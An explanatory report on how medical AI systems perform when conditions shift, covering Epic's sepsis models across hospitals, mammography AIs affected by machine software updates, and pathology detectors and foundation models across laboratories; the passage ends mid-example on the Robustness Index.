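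Suppose a hospital records 500 cases of sepsis one year and 100 of the patients die. The next year it records 800, because staff now notice 300 additional mild cases, and again 100 die. The odds of death fall by 43%, from 100:400 to 100:700, although no lives have been saved. The reported benefit may still be real, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out this explanation. The evidence on antibiotic timing conflicts. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the model made no difference to it.

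### The revised, locally trained model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had adopted it, while more than 100 still had the original.

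Wong and colleagues tested the revised model on 227,091 encounters, after each of the four health systems had trained it locally:

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
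| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The newer version of the model beat the original at every site. Its AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found similar results at Mass General Brigham, with one exception. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. But the alerts' precision rose in the same analysis, so the restriction may also have changed which patients they were comparing.

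Local training probably helped, but how much is uncertain because the algorithm changed at the same time and no site tested the new model without local training. Epic advises against relying on scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues' figures exclude patients who became septic in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Live alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the Sepsis-3 definition. This would make the model look more accurate than it is, although sepsis rates did not change after its introduction.

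Each system had trained the model on its own patients, so a mismatch with the training data probably does not explain the remaining differences between sites. The two systems with the lowest scores are referral centres for complex cases. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern inside one health system, where the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Patients are harder to rank by risk when all of them are seriously ill, as with the brain-injury patients in the SLIN trial.

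Thresholds still do not transfer between hospitals. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The model also still generates 21 to 35 alerts for every one that correctly predicts sepsis within the next 12 hours.

Even a correct alert may come too late. The median warning time before onset was 1.9 hours at Emory and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians suspect sepsis more easily in a survey about it than on a crowded ward, so the real difference may be smaller. Still, a model trained to predict the formal onset has the wrong target if doctors should act hours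 earlier.

### Results that held up

Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model from Duke University, did well at hospitals outside Duke. In 2020, Duke's own team had cautioned in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that their experience at a single centre might not carry over to other settings. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model on about 205,000 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites.

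A difference in setting weakens the contrast with the AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan. All four Summa sites were emergency departments, where Epic's revised model also does best, while the Michigan figure covers whole hospital stays. Several of the researchers also work at Duke, which developed Sepsis Watch, so the validation was external to the training data but not independent of the developer. The validation shows that a sepsis model can keep a high AUROC in a new health system, but not that Sepsis Watch would do so on a cancer ward.

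Some evidence also suggests stability over time. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the revised model's weekly performance over nearly six months in 2024. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the original model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as those without it. The number of alerts still differed greatly between the two groups.

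## Breast-screening AI on different mammography machines

The four health systems that trained Epic's sepsis model locally needed very different alert thresholds, but their patients, staff and records also differed, so it is hard to tell which difference was responsible. The cause is sometimes much easier to find in breast screening. One AI in Scotland began to flag about three times as many women after a software update on the X-ray machines, although the AI had not changed.

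Every three years, the UK invites women between 50 and 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. Two people normally read each woman's images, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. The recall rate is the share of women called back for more tests. A screening AI gives each woman's images a score and recommends recall if the score reaches the decision threshold.

### Scotland: a jump in recalls after a software update

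In 2023, researchers in Aberdeen reported testing Mia, an AI from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 past screens from NHS Grampian, the health service for that part of Scotland. Those screens had found 450 cancers. The region's five X-ray machines were all the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

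Mia ranked the women very well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But at Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, on a scale from 0 to 1, it would have recalled 47.7% of them, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. Mia caught 438 of the 450 cancers, but only 1.6% of the women it flagged had cancer.

The researchers then gave Kheiron labelled images from 12,200 women, 200 of them with cancer, and Kheiron used these to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938. With this threshold, Mia's recall rate still jumped on four of the machines, at different times.

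The timing of the jumps strongly suggested that the machines were responsible, since a change in the women who came for screening would probably have affected all the machines at once. Mia had stayed the same throughout. The researchers checked the technical data stored in the image headers and found that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' own software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, did not get the upgrade during the study. If more women had really had suspicious images after the upgrade, the first human reader's recall rate should also have risen, but it barely changed.

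| Monthly recall rate | Machine software 1.7 | Machine software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, threshold 0.2938 | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The upgrade explains this jump but not the original failure, because the preset threshold was wrong for these machines from the start. Only 18% of the screens came after the upgrade. Even if Mia had flagged every one of those women at the preset threshold, it must also have flagged at least 36% of the women screened before the upgrade.

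It is unclear what in the upgrade affected Mia. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) write that the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way hardly visible to the human eye. However, they identify the upgrade as version 1.10.0.412, which doesn't match the versions the Aberdeen researchers found in the headers.

Kheiron finally set two thresholds, 0.2712 for the old machine software and 0.4319 for the new. Mia would therefore recall a woman with a score of 0.35 if her machine ran the old software, but not if it ran the new one. There were so few cancers from after the upgrade that the researchers had to supply 35 more cases to make the second threshold reliable. They compared the results on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set the thresholds:

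| | Sensitivity | Recall rate | Cancers found (of 303) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 98.3% | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 91.4% | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 86.1% | 5.4% | 261 |

With the new thresholds, about 16,000 fewer women would have been recalled, but 21 more cancers would have been missed. According to the University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?*, tuning was necessary to return Mia's performance to expected levels. Even after tuning, Mia flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader, so it could hardly decide recalls on its own. Kheiron recommends using it with human readers. Some of the extra recalls would have been useful, though, because Mia flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after the readers have found nothing.

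### England: good results on old images, too many recalls on new ones

Google's screening AI had trouble with the same model of machine. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested it on 115,973 past screens from five English services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. They followed the women for 39 months and treated later cancers as misses, which makes every sensitivity look low. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. When Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers that screening found at the time, the AI's AUROC was 0.978.

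Kelly and colleagues then ran the AI on new screens at 12 sites of two London services in the winter of 2023 to 2024. This was a silent trial, so the AI's output did not affect anyone's care. They had used older images to choose a threshold for each service, and they wanted the AI's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. After about two weeks, the recall rate was far above that limit, so they raised the thresholds.

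| Recall rate | AI, service 1 | First reader, service 1 | AI, service 2 | First reader, service 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10% | 4.7% |

The adjustment brought service 1 exactly to the limit, partly because the first reader was now recalling more women. Service 2 was still more than three points over it. The AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so the AI's ranking seems to have stayed accurate and the threshold was the main problem. But with only 73 cancers in the live test, a modest loss of accuracy would be hard to detect.

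The problem was already visible in the past screens. The AI's recall rate was 10.9% on the Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia. Only 4,692 of the past screens, about 4%, came from the newer machine, so the problem hardly affected the overall result, but a stress test on that machine alone would have revealed it.

Kelly and colleagues think the newer machine contributed to the excess recalls in the live test. They also point out that human readers had become more specific in the eight years since the images used for tuning were taken, and that the mix of cases had changed. They did not measure these effects separately, so the evidence that the machine was responsible is weaker than in Scotland, where the cause was clear from the dates of the upgrades.

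The team monitored the recall rate because it was available immediately, whereas interval cancers can take years to appear. The recall rate is an imperfect substitute for accuracy, since an AI that flagged 6% of women at random would also have met the target at both services. It also varied a lot from week to week, which makes gradual drift hard to spot.

### Switzerland: one machine with very low scores

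In Scotland and England, the AI flagged too many women, and the obvious response was to raise the threshold. In the Swiss canton of St. Gallen, an AI flagged too few women on one type of machine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI, a commercial system from iCAD that gives each screen a score up to 100, on 22,673 screens from 2022 and 2023. The median score was 10 on the screening programme's Siemens machines, 8 on its GE machines and 3 on its Philips machines. Differences in age, breast density and medical history did not explain the gap.

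Blum and colleagues looked for the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all the machines together and then for each one. The common threshold was 23.

| Machine | Cancers | Sensitivity at 23 | Own threshold | Sensitivity at own threshold | Specificity at own threshold | Sensitivity of human double reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Mammomat Inspiration | 74 | 90.5% | 37 | 87.8% | 87.6% | 83.8% |
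| Philips MicroDose L50 | 35 | 65.7% | 16 | 77.1% | 92.0% | 94.3% |
| GE Senographe Pristina | 21 | 90.5% | 30 | 90.5% | 83.1% | 95.2% |

On the Siemens and GE machines, using separate thresholds greatly reduced the number of women flagged, and the AI missed at most two more cancers. On the Philips machine, the AI found 23 of 35 cancers at the common threshold and 27 at the machine's own threshold. Human double reading had found 33. The comparison favours the humans because most of the cancers are in the data only because the readers found them, but this bias applies to all three machines.

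A new threshold is enough when women with cancer still score above nearly all women without it, as they did in Scotland. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* (2023) gives another example, in which an AI's sensitivity at a threshold of 10 was 90.1% on Siemens machines and 81.8% on another manufacturer's, although the AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.93 and 0.92. A lower threshold on the second manufacturer's machines should recover most of the lost sensitivity, but it would also cause some more false alarms.

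On the Philips machine at a threshold of 16, the AI had both lower sensitivity and lower specificity than human double reading, whose specificity was 96.9%. Raising or lowering the threshold would worsen one of the two, so no threshold could have matched the readers on both. The same is true on the GE machine, but there the AI missed only one more cancer than the readers.

The AI may rank women less accurately on Philips images, but the evidence is not conclusive. At each machine's best threshold, sensitivity and specificity added up to 169 points on the Philips, 175 on the Siemens and 174 on the GE, a small difference for a sample with 35 cancers. Some of the low sensitivity on the Philips machine also comes from the choice of threshold, which produced fewer false alarms there than on the other two machines. Because Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, all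 three thresholds would probably do somewhat worse on new women.

Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI was trained on too few Philips images. An iCAD executive told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. If so, the AI needs further training on Philips images. Until then, a programme could accept more false alarms on the Philips machine to catch more cancers, or stop using the AI on it, as Blum and colleagues suggest for devices where adjustment fails.

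The different scales can also mislead radiologists who see the scores. The median score of a cancer found at screening was 28 on the Philips machine and 75 on the Siemens machine. A radiologist who is used to Siemens images might see a 28 and dismiss a finding that deserves attention.

### Keeping thresholds up to date

Setting a separate threshold for each machine and software version would be harder across the UK than in a region with five identical machines. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 UK mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024 and found seven models, each running two to seven software versions, for a total of 36 combinations. Image processing and X-ray dose varied too. Some Siemens machines used a dose 50% above the standard, and one screening centre had image processing that appeared nowhere else.

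Many of these differences may not affect an AI's scores. Mackenzie and colleagues examined settings, not AI scores, and some software updates do not change the images. But a screening service cannot easily tell in advance which updates are harmless, because manufacturers' notes are not always complete. The service may also be unable to undo an update.

Setting each threshold with labelled images is slow, as cancers are rare and confirming them takes time. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a correction that needs no labels. Several of them worked for Kheiron, though they tested the method on a simpler network than Mia. It gives each score from a new machine the value that holds the same rank on a reference machine. If F(s) is the share of scores at or below s, the corrected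 score is

s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s)).

Suppose 5% of women score above 0.30 on the old machine, but 5% score above 0.45 on the new one. The method converts a score of 0.45 on the new machine to 0.30. A threshold of 0.30 then flags 5% of women on each machine.

Roschewitz and colleagues set a threshold on Hologic images and applied it to images from machines the network had not been trained on. On an IMS Giotto machine in Hungary, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect) was 0.30 before the correction and 0.65 after it. The correction hardly changed this figure on Siemens and GE machines, because the shift had mainly raised either sensitivity or specificity and lowered the other, but it restored the intended balance between them. Images from about 250 women screened on the new machine were enough for the correction. In a simulated software update that sharpened the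 images, the correction used the previous two weeks of screens and adapted quickly.

The correction assumes that cancer is about equally common among the women on both machines. If women at a new site were at much higher risk, more of them should get high scores, but the method would lower those scores and miss some cancers. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown. The method also leaves the women's ranking unchanged, so it would raise the Philips scores in St. Gallen to the level of the others but could not fix a poor ranking.

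### When the AI itself is updated

Updates to the AI can change what a score means even if the machines stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial AI, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screens. All the images came from one model of Siemens machine. Transpara sorts screens into ten risk levels, and a 10 indicates high risk.

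| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, cancers found at screening | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| Share of all screens with a score of 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening with a score of 10 (of 737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers with a score of 10 (of 200) | 90 | 89 |
| Readers' false alarms with a score of 10 (of 3,071) | 774 | 963 |

The new version is better overall, but not for every woman. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10 and 11 fell below it. Both radiologists had judged three of those 11 suspicious. The total for interval cancers barely changed because 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 fell below it. The new version also matched the radiologists' false alarms more often, which could make it less useful as a check on their work.

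A trial therefore provides evidence about the software version it used. In MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, version 1.7 determined whether each woman's mammogram got one reader or two, and screening found 29% more cancers than standard double reading. Larsen and colleagues think that version 2.1 might find even more, but we cannot infer this from MASAI because the newer version's effect on recalls and false alarms is unknown. Retesting after each update is feasible. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) describes an AI that its developer updated in months 9 and 15 of live monitoring, with accuracy tested after each update.

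### The return to Grampian

NHS Grampian later used a newer version of Mia in its live screening service for a study called GEMINI. Much of the original research team ran the study, between February and October 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women. Two people read each woman's images as usual, without seeing Mia's output. If they decided against recall but Mia had flagged the woman for recall, a panel of two or three senior readers reviewed the images.

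The panel reviewed 1,345 women (12.4%), recalled 55 and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by routine reading, a 10.4% increase in detection. One in five of the women recalled by the panel had cancer, about the same as in routine screening at the centre. Most reviews took less than 30 seconds. In more than half of the cases it dismissed, the panel did so because there was no notable change from earlier mammograms, which Mia could not take into account.

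This is stronger evidence of benefit than the retrospective studies provide, because the readers acted on Mia's output and biopsies or surgery confirmed the cancers. No one yet knows whether the extra detections will reduce interval cancers. The reported saving of up to 31% of the reading work is also less certain, because it comes from a simulation in which Mia replaced the second reader whenever its output matched the first reader's decision not to recall a woman. In practice, first readers might behave differently if they knew that no second person would check their decision.

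Having learned from the earlier failure, the team paused all hardware and software changes to the X-ray machines during the study, but the machines were already running version 1.10 of their software when it began. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia first, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so de Vries and colleagues used thresholds based on the earlier Grampian data. Mia's recall rate was 14.6%, compared with 13.0% in the retrospective study. The difference could be natural variation or an effect of the newer machine software. Because the panel reviewed every additional case before anyone contacted the woman, a threshold that was slightly too low would mostly have added to the readers' work.

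GEMINI tested one AI in one region under these controlled conditions. According to the University of Glasgow, a larger UK trial planned to start in autumn 2025 will assess several AIs on 660,000 women.

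## Tumour detectors on tissue slides from another laboratory

Pathologists look at tissue slides under a microscope to find tumours and judge how aggressive they are. Networks that do the same work receive digital scans of the slides. The software update in Scotland altered one step between the patient and the AI, but a tissue slide goes through several steps, some of them done by hand, and each laboratory does them in its own way.

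### From tissue to pixels

A technician fixes the tissue in formalin to stop it decaying, then embeds it in wax and cuts slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. The slices are almost transparent, so the technician adds two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the slide at high magnification, and the image can take up several gigabytes.

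These steps change the pixels without changing the disease. Delayed fixation blurs the detail inside cells. A thicker slice holds more dye, so it looks darker, and parts of it may be out of focus. Longer staining makes the colour stronger, and another supplier's dye may have a slightly different hue. Scanners also differ in colour, sharpness and depth of field. Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* that pathologists easily disregard such differences, but networks sometimes struggle to.

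The usual remedies deal with differences in colour. Lafarge, Pluim and colleagues (2019) describe two of them in *Learning Domain-Invariant Representations of Histological Images*. Stain normalisation recolours the images so that they all look as if they came from the same laboratory. Stain augmentation varies the colours during training, so that the network learns not to depend on them.

### Separating the two dyes

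Both remedies typically start by working out how much of each dye is in each pixel. A layer of dye absorbs a fixed share of the light that reaches it. If one layer of haematoxylin lets through half of the red light, two layers let through a quarter. Optical density (OD) turns this multiplication into addition:

OD = −log₁₀(I / I₀),

where I is the brightness of the pixel and I₀ is the brightness of clear glass. One such layer has an optical density of 0.30 and two layers have 0.60. Each pixel has three densities, for red, green and blue, and together they are a weighted sum of the two dyes:

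OD = a_H · h + a_E · e.

Here h and e are the colours of haematoxylin and eosin, each a set of three numbers, and a_H and a_E are the amounts of each dye in the pixel.

Typical values are h = (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) and e = (0.07, 0.99, 0.11). With these values, a pixel in a nucleus with a_H = 1 and a_E = 0.5 has red, green and blue values of 53, 16 and 115 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If another laboratory's slide takes up 30% more haematoxylin, a_H rises to 1.3 and the same pixel has values of 34, 10 and 94. The change in a_H alone lowers all three colour values by different amounts.

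Stain normalisation reverses this change. A widely used method, which Macenko and colleagues published in 2009, works as follows:

1. Convert every pixel to optical density and discard the nearly clear ones, which are mostly glass.
2. Plot the remaining pixels in three dimensions, one for each colour. Since each pixel is a mixture of two dyes, the points lie close to a plane, which the software finds.
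3. Within the plane, the points fan out between two edges. Pixels near one edge are almost pure haematoxylin, and pixels near the other are almost pure eosin. The directions of the edges give h and e for this image.
4. Calculate a_H and a_E for every pixel.
5. Rescale the amounts so that the strongest staining matches that of a chosen reference image.
6. Rebuild the image with the reference image's h and e.

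This can correct differences in the hue and strength of the dyes, but it can't restore detail lost to poor fixation or a blurred scan. It can also recolour tissue wrongly. A small image of scar tissue may contain hardly any nuclei, and so no pure haematoxylin, and the software then treats a shade of pink as haematoxylin. Rescaling can remove medically useful differences too. Many tumours have unusually dark nuclei, and if an image is full of them, matching its strongest staining to the reference makes them look ordinary. The score correction for mammography machines also removes differences that may come from the patients. Estimating the dyes from the whole slide reduces both risks, but the model allows for only two dyes, so ink or the brown pigment in some melanomas can still cause errors.

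Stain augmentation uses the same separation but does not need a reference image. During training, the software multiplies a_H and a_E by random factors, perhaps between 0.8 and 1.2, and rebuilds the image. The network trains on the same nucleus with weaker and stronger staining but always with the same label, so the exact shade stops being a useful clue. After training, new slides need no processing, so an unusual slide cannot be recoloured badly. However, the developers have to guess the range of variation in advance. If the range is too narrow, it won't cover the next laboratory's staining, and if it is too wide, the network may learn to ignore colour differences that matter.

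### Camelyon17: one hospital, ten different results

Camelyon17, the hospital dataset in WILDS, consists of 50 slides from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The slides are cut into about 456,000 patches of 96 by 96 pixels. Half the patches contain tumour in their central area, so random guessing is 50% accurate.

Koh and colleagues trained on three hospitals, used the fourth to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and tested on the fifth. They picked the fifth because its patches looked the most distinctive. They repeated the training ten times for standard training and for three methods meant to cope with shifts. CORAL pushes the network towards internal features with similar statistics at every hospital. IRM looks for features that work with the same classifier everywhere, and Group DRO concentrates on the training hospital with the highest error.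 The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

| Tested on | Standard training | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three training hospitals | 93.2% (5.2) | 93.7% (5.2) | 91.6% (7.7) | 95.4% (3.6) |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9% (3.1) | 85.5% (2.2) | 86.2% (1.4) | 86.2% (1.4) |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% (6.4) | 68.4% (7.3) | 64.2% (8.1) | 59.5% (7.7) |

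The drop of 23 points with standard training probably overstates the effect of changing hospitals. The test patches from the training hospitals came from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so they were unusually easy. In a fairer test, Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine slides rose by about 12 points, from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the patches cannot simply have been too hard. Adding more slides from that hospital might have raised accuracy further.

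The standard deviation of 6.4 points is as important as the average. The ten runs used the same images, network and settings, differing only in random choices such as the network's starting weights. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, one run in three falls outside the range from 64% to 77%, and two runs of the same method differ by about 7 points on average. A team that ran standard training ten times and published only the best result would typically report about 80%, which would look like a 10-point improvement over standard training.

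A single result on this hospital is therefore weak evidence about whether one method is better than another. Averages over ten runs are much more reliable. CORAL averaged 11 points lower than standard training, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance, but Group DRO averaged only 2 points lower, which could easily be chance. Koh and colleagues require ten runs from anyone who submits a Camelyon17 result, compared with three for their other datasets.

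Developers also can't just keep the best run, because Koh and colleagues found that accuracy on the training hospitals and the fourth hospital did not reliably identify the runs that did well at the fifth. This is probably because several combinations of colour and shape separate tumour from normal tissue in the training images, and which one a run learns depends on chance. Even ten runs measure performance at only one hospital, and results can vary widely between hospitals, as the 15-point difference between the fourth and fifth shows.

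### Counting dividing cells

Differences in staining are the main source of variation between the Camelyon17 hospitals. The MIDOG (Mitosis Domain Generalization) challenges test what happens when the tumour type changes as well. Competitors build detectors of mitotic figures, which are dividing cells. Pathologists count these cells because tumours with many of them tend to be more aggressive. Each detector receives a single F1 score, pooled over all the test images.

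*Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2022) describes the first challenge, held in 2021, which used human breast cancer slides from several scanners. *Ensemble YOLO Framework for Multi-Domain Mitotic Figure Detection in Histopathology Images* (2025) reports that scores were high but fell on images from unseen scanners. The second challenge added other tumours, laboratories and species. *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2023) reports that nine teams trained detectors on 405 human and canine cases, and that these were tested on 100 cases of ten tumour types from humans, dogs and cats. The best F1 was 0.764.

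The organisers also entered detectors of their own, and two of these are especially informative. They had the same basic design, but one had trained only on human breast cancer. The other had trained on a mix of human and canine tumours with stain augmentation. Their overall F1 scores were 0.513 and 0.714, but the difference was concentrated in a few tumours:

| Test tumour | Laboratory | Breast cancer training | Mixed training and stain augmentation |
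|---|---|---|---|
| Human bladder cancer | Erlangen | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Human colon cancer | Utrecht | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Canine mast cell tumour | Berlin | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Canine spleen tumour | Vienna | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Feline soft-tissue tumour | Vienna | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Canine breast cancer | Vienna | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Feline lymphoma | Vienna | 0.08 | 0.66 |

All four tumours with large gains came from the Vienna laboratory, and the way Vienna prepares its slides is a plausible cause. The scanner model cannot fully explain the gains, because Erlangen scanned the bladder tumours on the same model. Species cannot fully explain them either, because the first detector did well on the canine tumours from Berlin. The second detector's mixed training set included two other tumour types from Vienna, but the comparison cannot separate the benefit of those slides from that of stain augmentation.

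The competitors' scores also fell in unfamiliar conditions, though by less. F1 was about 0.06 lower for cats than for dogs. It was 0.05 lower for tumours with long, spindle-shaped cells, which were absent from training, than for tumours whose cells form clusters. It was 0.11 lower on a new scanner than on a familiar one, but all the images from the new scanner showed tumours of the brain or its membranes and came from a new laboratory, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether the change of scanner, tumour type or laboratory mattered most.

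Some errors come from the labels. Aubreville and colleagues restained the slides with an antibody that marks dividing cells, and an expert used the new stain to relabel them. The original labels, which three pathologists had decided by majority vote, lacked 29% of the dividing cells in the new ones. Against the new labels, two of those pathologists had F1 scores of 0.736 and 0.700, so the detectors would have been unlikely to reach an F1 near 1 even without a shift. Differences in labelling may also explain why the winning team's score fell slightly, to 0.749, when it added a public dataset labelled by other people using a different procedure.

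### Normalisation and augmentation compared

Stain augmentation has worked better. Koh and colleagues cite *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, by Tellez and colleagues, as evidence that it can close the performance gap between hospitals on a variant of Camelyon17 with only one training hospital. WILDS therefore has a separate leaderboard for methods that alter the colours, so that they do not compete with general-purpose methods.

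Zamanitajeddin and colleagues ran the largest comparison, testing 30 algorithms on three tasks: finding tumour in Camelyon17, telling dividing cells from look-alikes in the 2022 MIDOG data, and finding tumour in a new dataset of four cancer types. They held out each hospital or tumour type in turn as the unseen test domain, and repeated everything on reduced versions of the datasets. With nine runs per combination, the total was 7,560. Stain augmentation and pretraining on unlabelled tissue images consistently did better than the other methods, including Macenko's normalisation. Both methods can be added to standard training without a special rule for balancing one domain against another.

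This finding has two limitations. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues normalised all their images to a single reference, and another reference or normalisation method might have done better. The pretrained network had also learned from the public cancer archive that supplied the images of the four cancer types, so those cancers may not have been entirely new to it. Larger pretrained models have not solved the problem. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) could still identify the hospital from the features of all 20 models they examined. Akebli and Della Mea (2026) found that performance dropped on new scanners in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*.

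The advantage of stain augmentation seems smaller when more than the stain changes. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compared 28 algorithms on the MIDOG data alone. Stain augmentation came first, but RSC, a general method that trains a network without the features it relies on most, was close behind with an F1 of 75.7%. The 2022 challenge gives only weak evidence about whether stain augmentation or normalisation is better, because the teams' networks and training differed in many other ways. The three teams that used stain augmentation scored 0.764, 0.685 and 0.666, and the one team that used normalisation scored 0.671. The runner-up used neither and scored 0.757.

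### A shift within the same slide

The 2025 challenge revealed a loss that no colour correction could repair. Earlier challenges had tested detectors only in hotspots, the areas where a pathologist expects the most dividing cells. Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Mitosis Detection in the Wild*, took 122 slides of 12 tumour types and added two more areas from nearly every slide. They chose one at random and the other because it was full of dying cells, ink and other things that a detector might mistake for dividing cells. The averages over all teams were:

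| Area | F1 | Sensitivity | Share of detections that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | 0.735 | 68.2% | 80.5% |
| Random | 0.638 | 68.5% | 61.4% |
| Many look-alikes | 0.479 | 66.2% | 40.0% |

The three areas of a slide share the same dyes and scanner, so the difference lies in the tissue. The detectors found nearly the same share of dividing cells in all three areas, but they raised many more false alarms per true detection outside the hotspots, partly because dividing cells are rarer there.

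A team's score in hotspots was also a poor predictor of its score among look-alikes. The correlation was 0.36, but with so few teams the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.75. Six teams combined the outputs of several networks, which raised their F1 by an average of 1.5 points overall and 2.2 points among look-alikes, far less than the 26-point difference between the areas. Almost all the teams had used training data that included fully labelled slides, so training only on hotspots does not explain the loss. Aubreville and colleagues suspect that existing datasets are still not varied enough, and they advise against running current detectors on whole slides without first validating them on a wider selection of areas.

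## Pathology foundation models that record the hospital of origin

Stain augmentation and pretraining on unlabelled tissue images were the two methods that worked best on slides from other laboratories. Pathology foundation models use this kind of pretraining on a much larger scale, in some cases on more than a million slides. Developers then build tumour detectors, grading systems and tests that predict mutations from these models. The models recognise tissue very well, but they also record which hospital a slide came from.

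A pathology foundation model works on tiles, small squares cut from a slide image and often 224 pixels wide. It converts each tile into an embedding, a list of roughly 500 to 2,500 numbers. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning, but similar tiles tend to have similar embeddings. To make a tumour detector, developers compute embeddings for some labelled tiles and train a small classifier on them, usually without changing the foundation model. For a whole-slide diagnosis, another small network first combines the embeddings of all the slide's tiles.

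The classifier receives only the embedding, not the image. If one number in the embedding is high for every tile from hospital A, and most of the training tumours come from A, the classifier can use that number as a shortcut, as the X-ray networks did. If another team uses the same foundation model for a different cancer, the same number will be in its classifier's input. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) points out that any trace of the laboratory or scanner in the embedding passes to the models that use it. According to *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug and colleagues, 2026), colour remedies also have less effect when applied only while training the classifier, because pretraining has already fixed the features.

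The embedding retains a trace of the hospital because pretraining uses no diagnoses and, as Grisi and colleagues explain, rewards a model for capturing any structure that recurs in the images. The shade of pink that a laboratory's staining produces recurs as reliably as a type of cell, so the model learns to capture both.

### The Robustness Index

The Robustness Index measures whether tiles with similar embeddings tend to share a tissue type or a hospital. Take a tumour tile from hospital A and find the ten tiles whose embeddings are closest to its own:

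| | Tumour | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 5 | 3 |
| Other hospitals | 1 | 1 |

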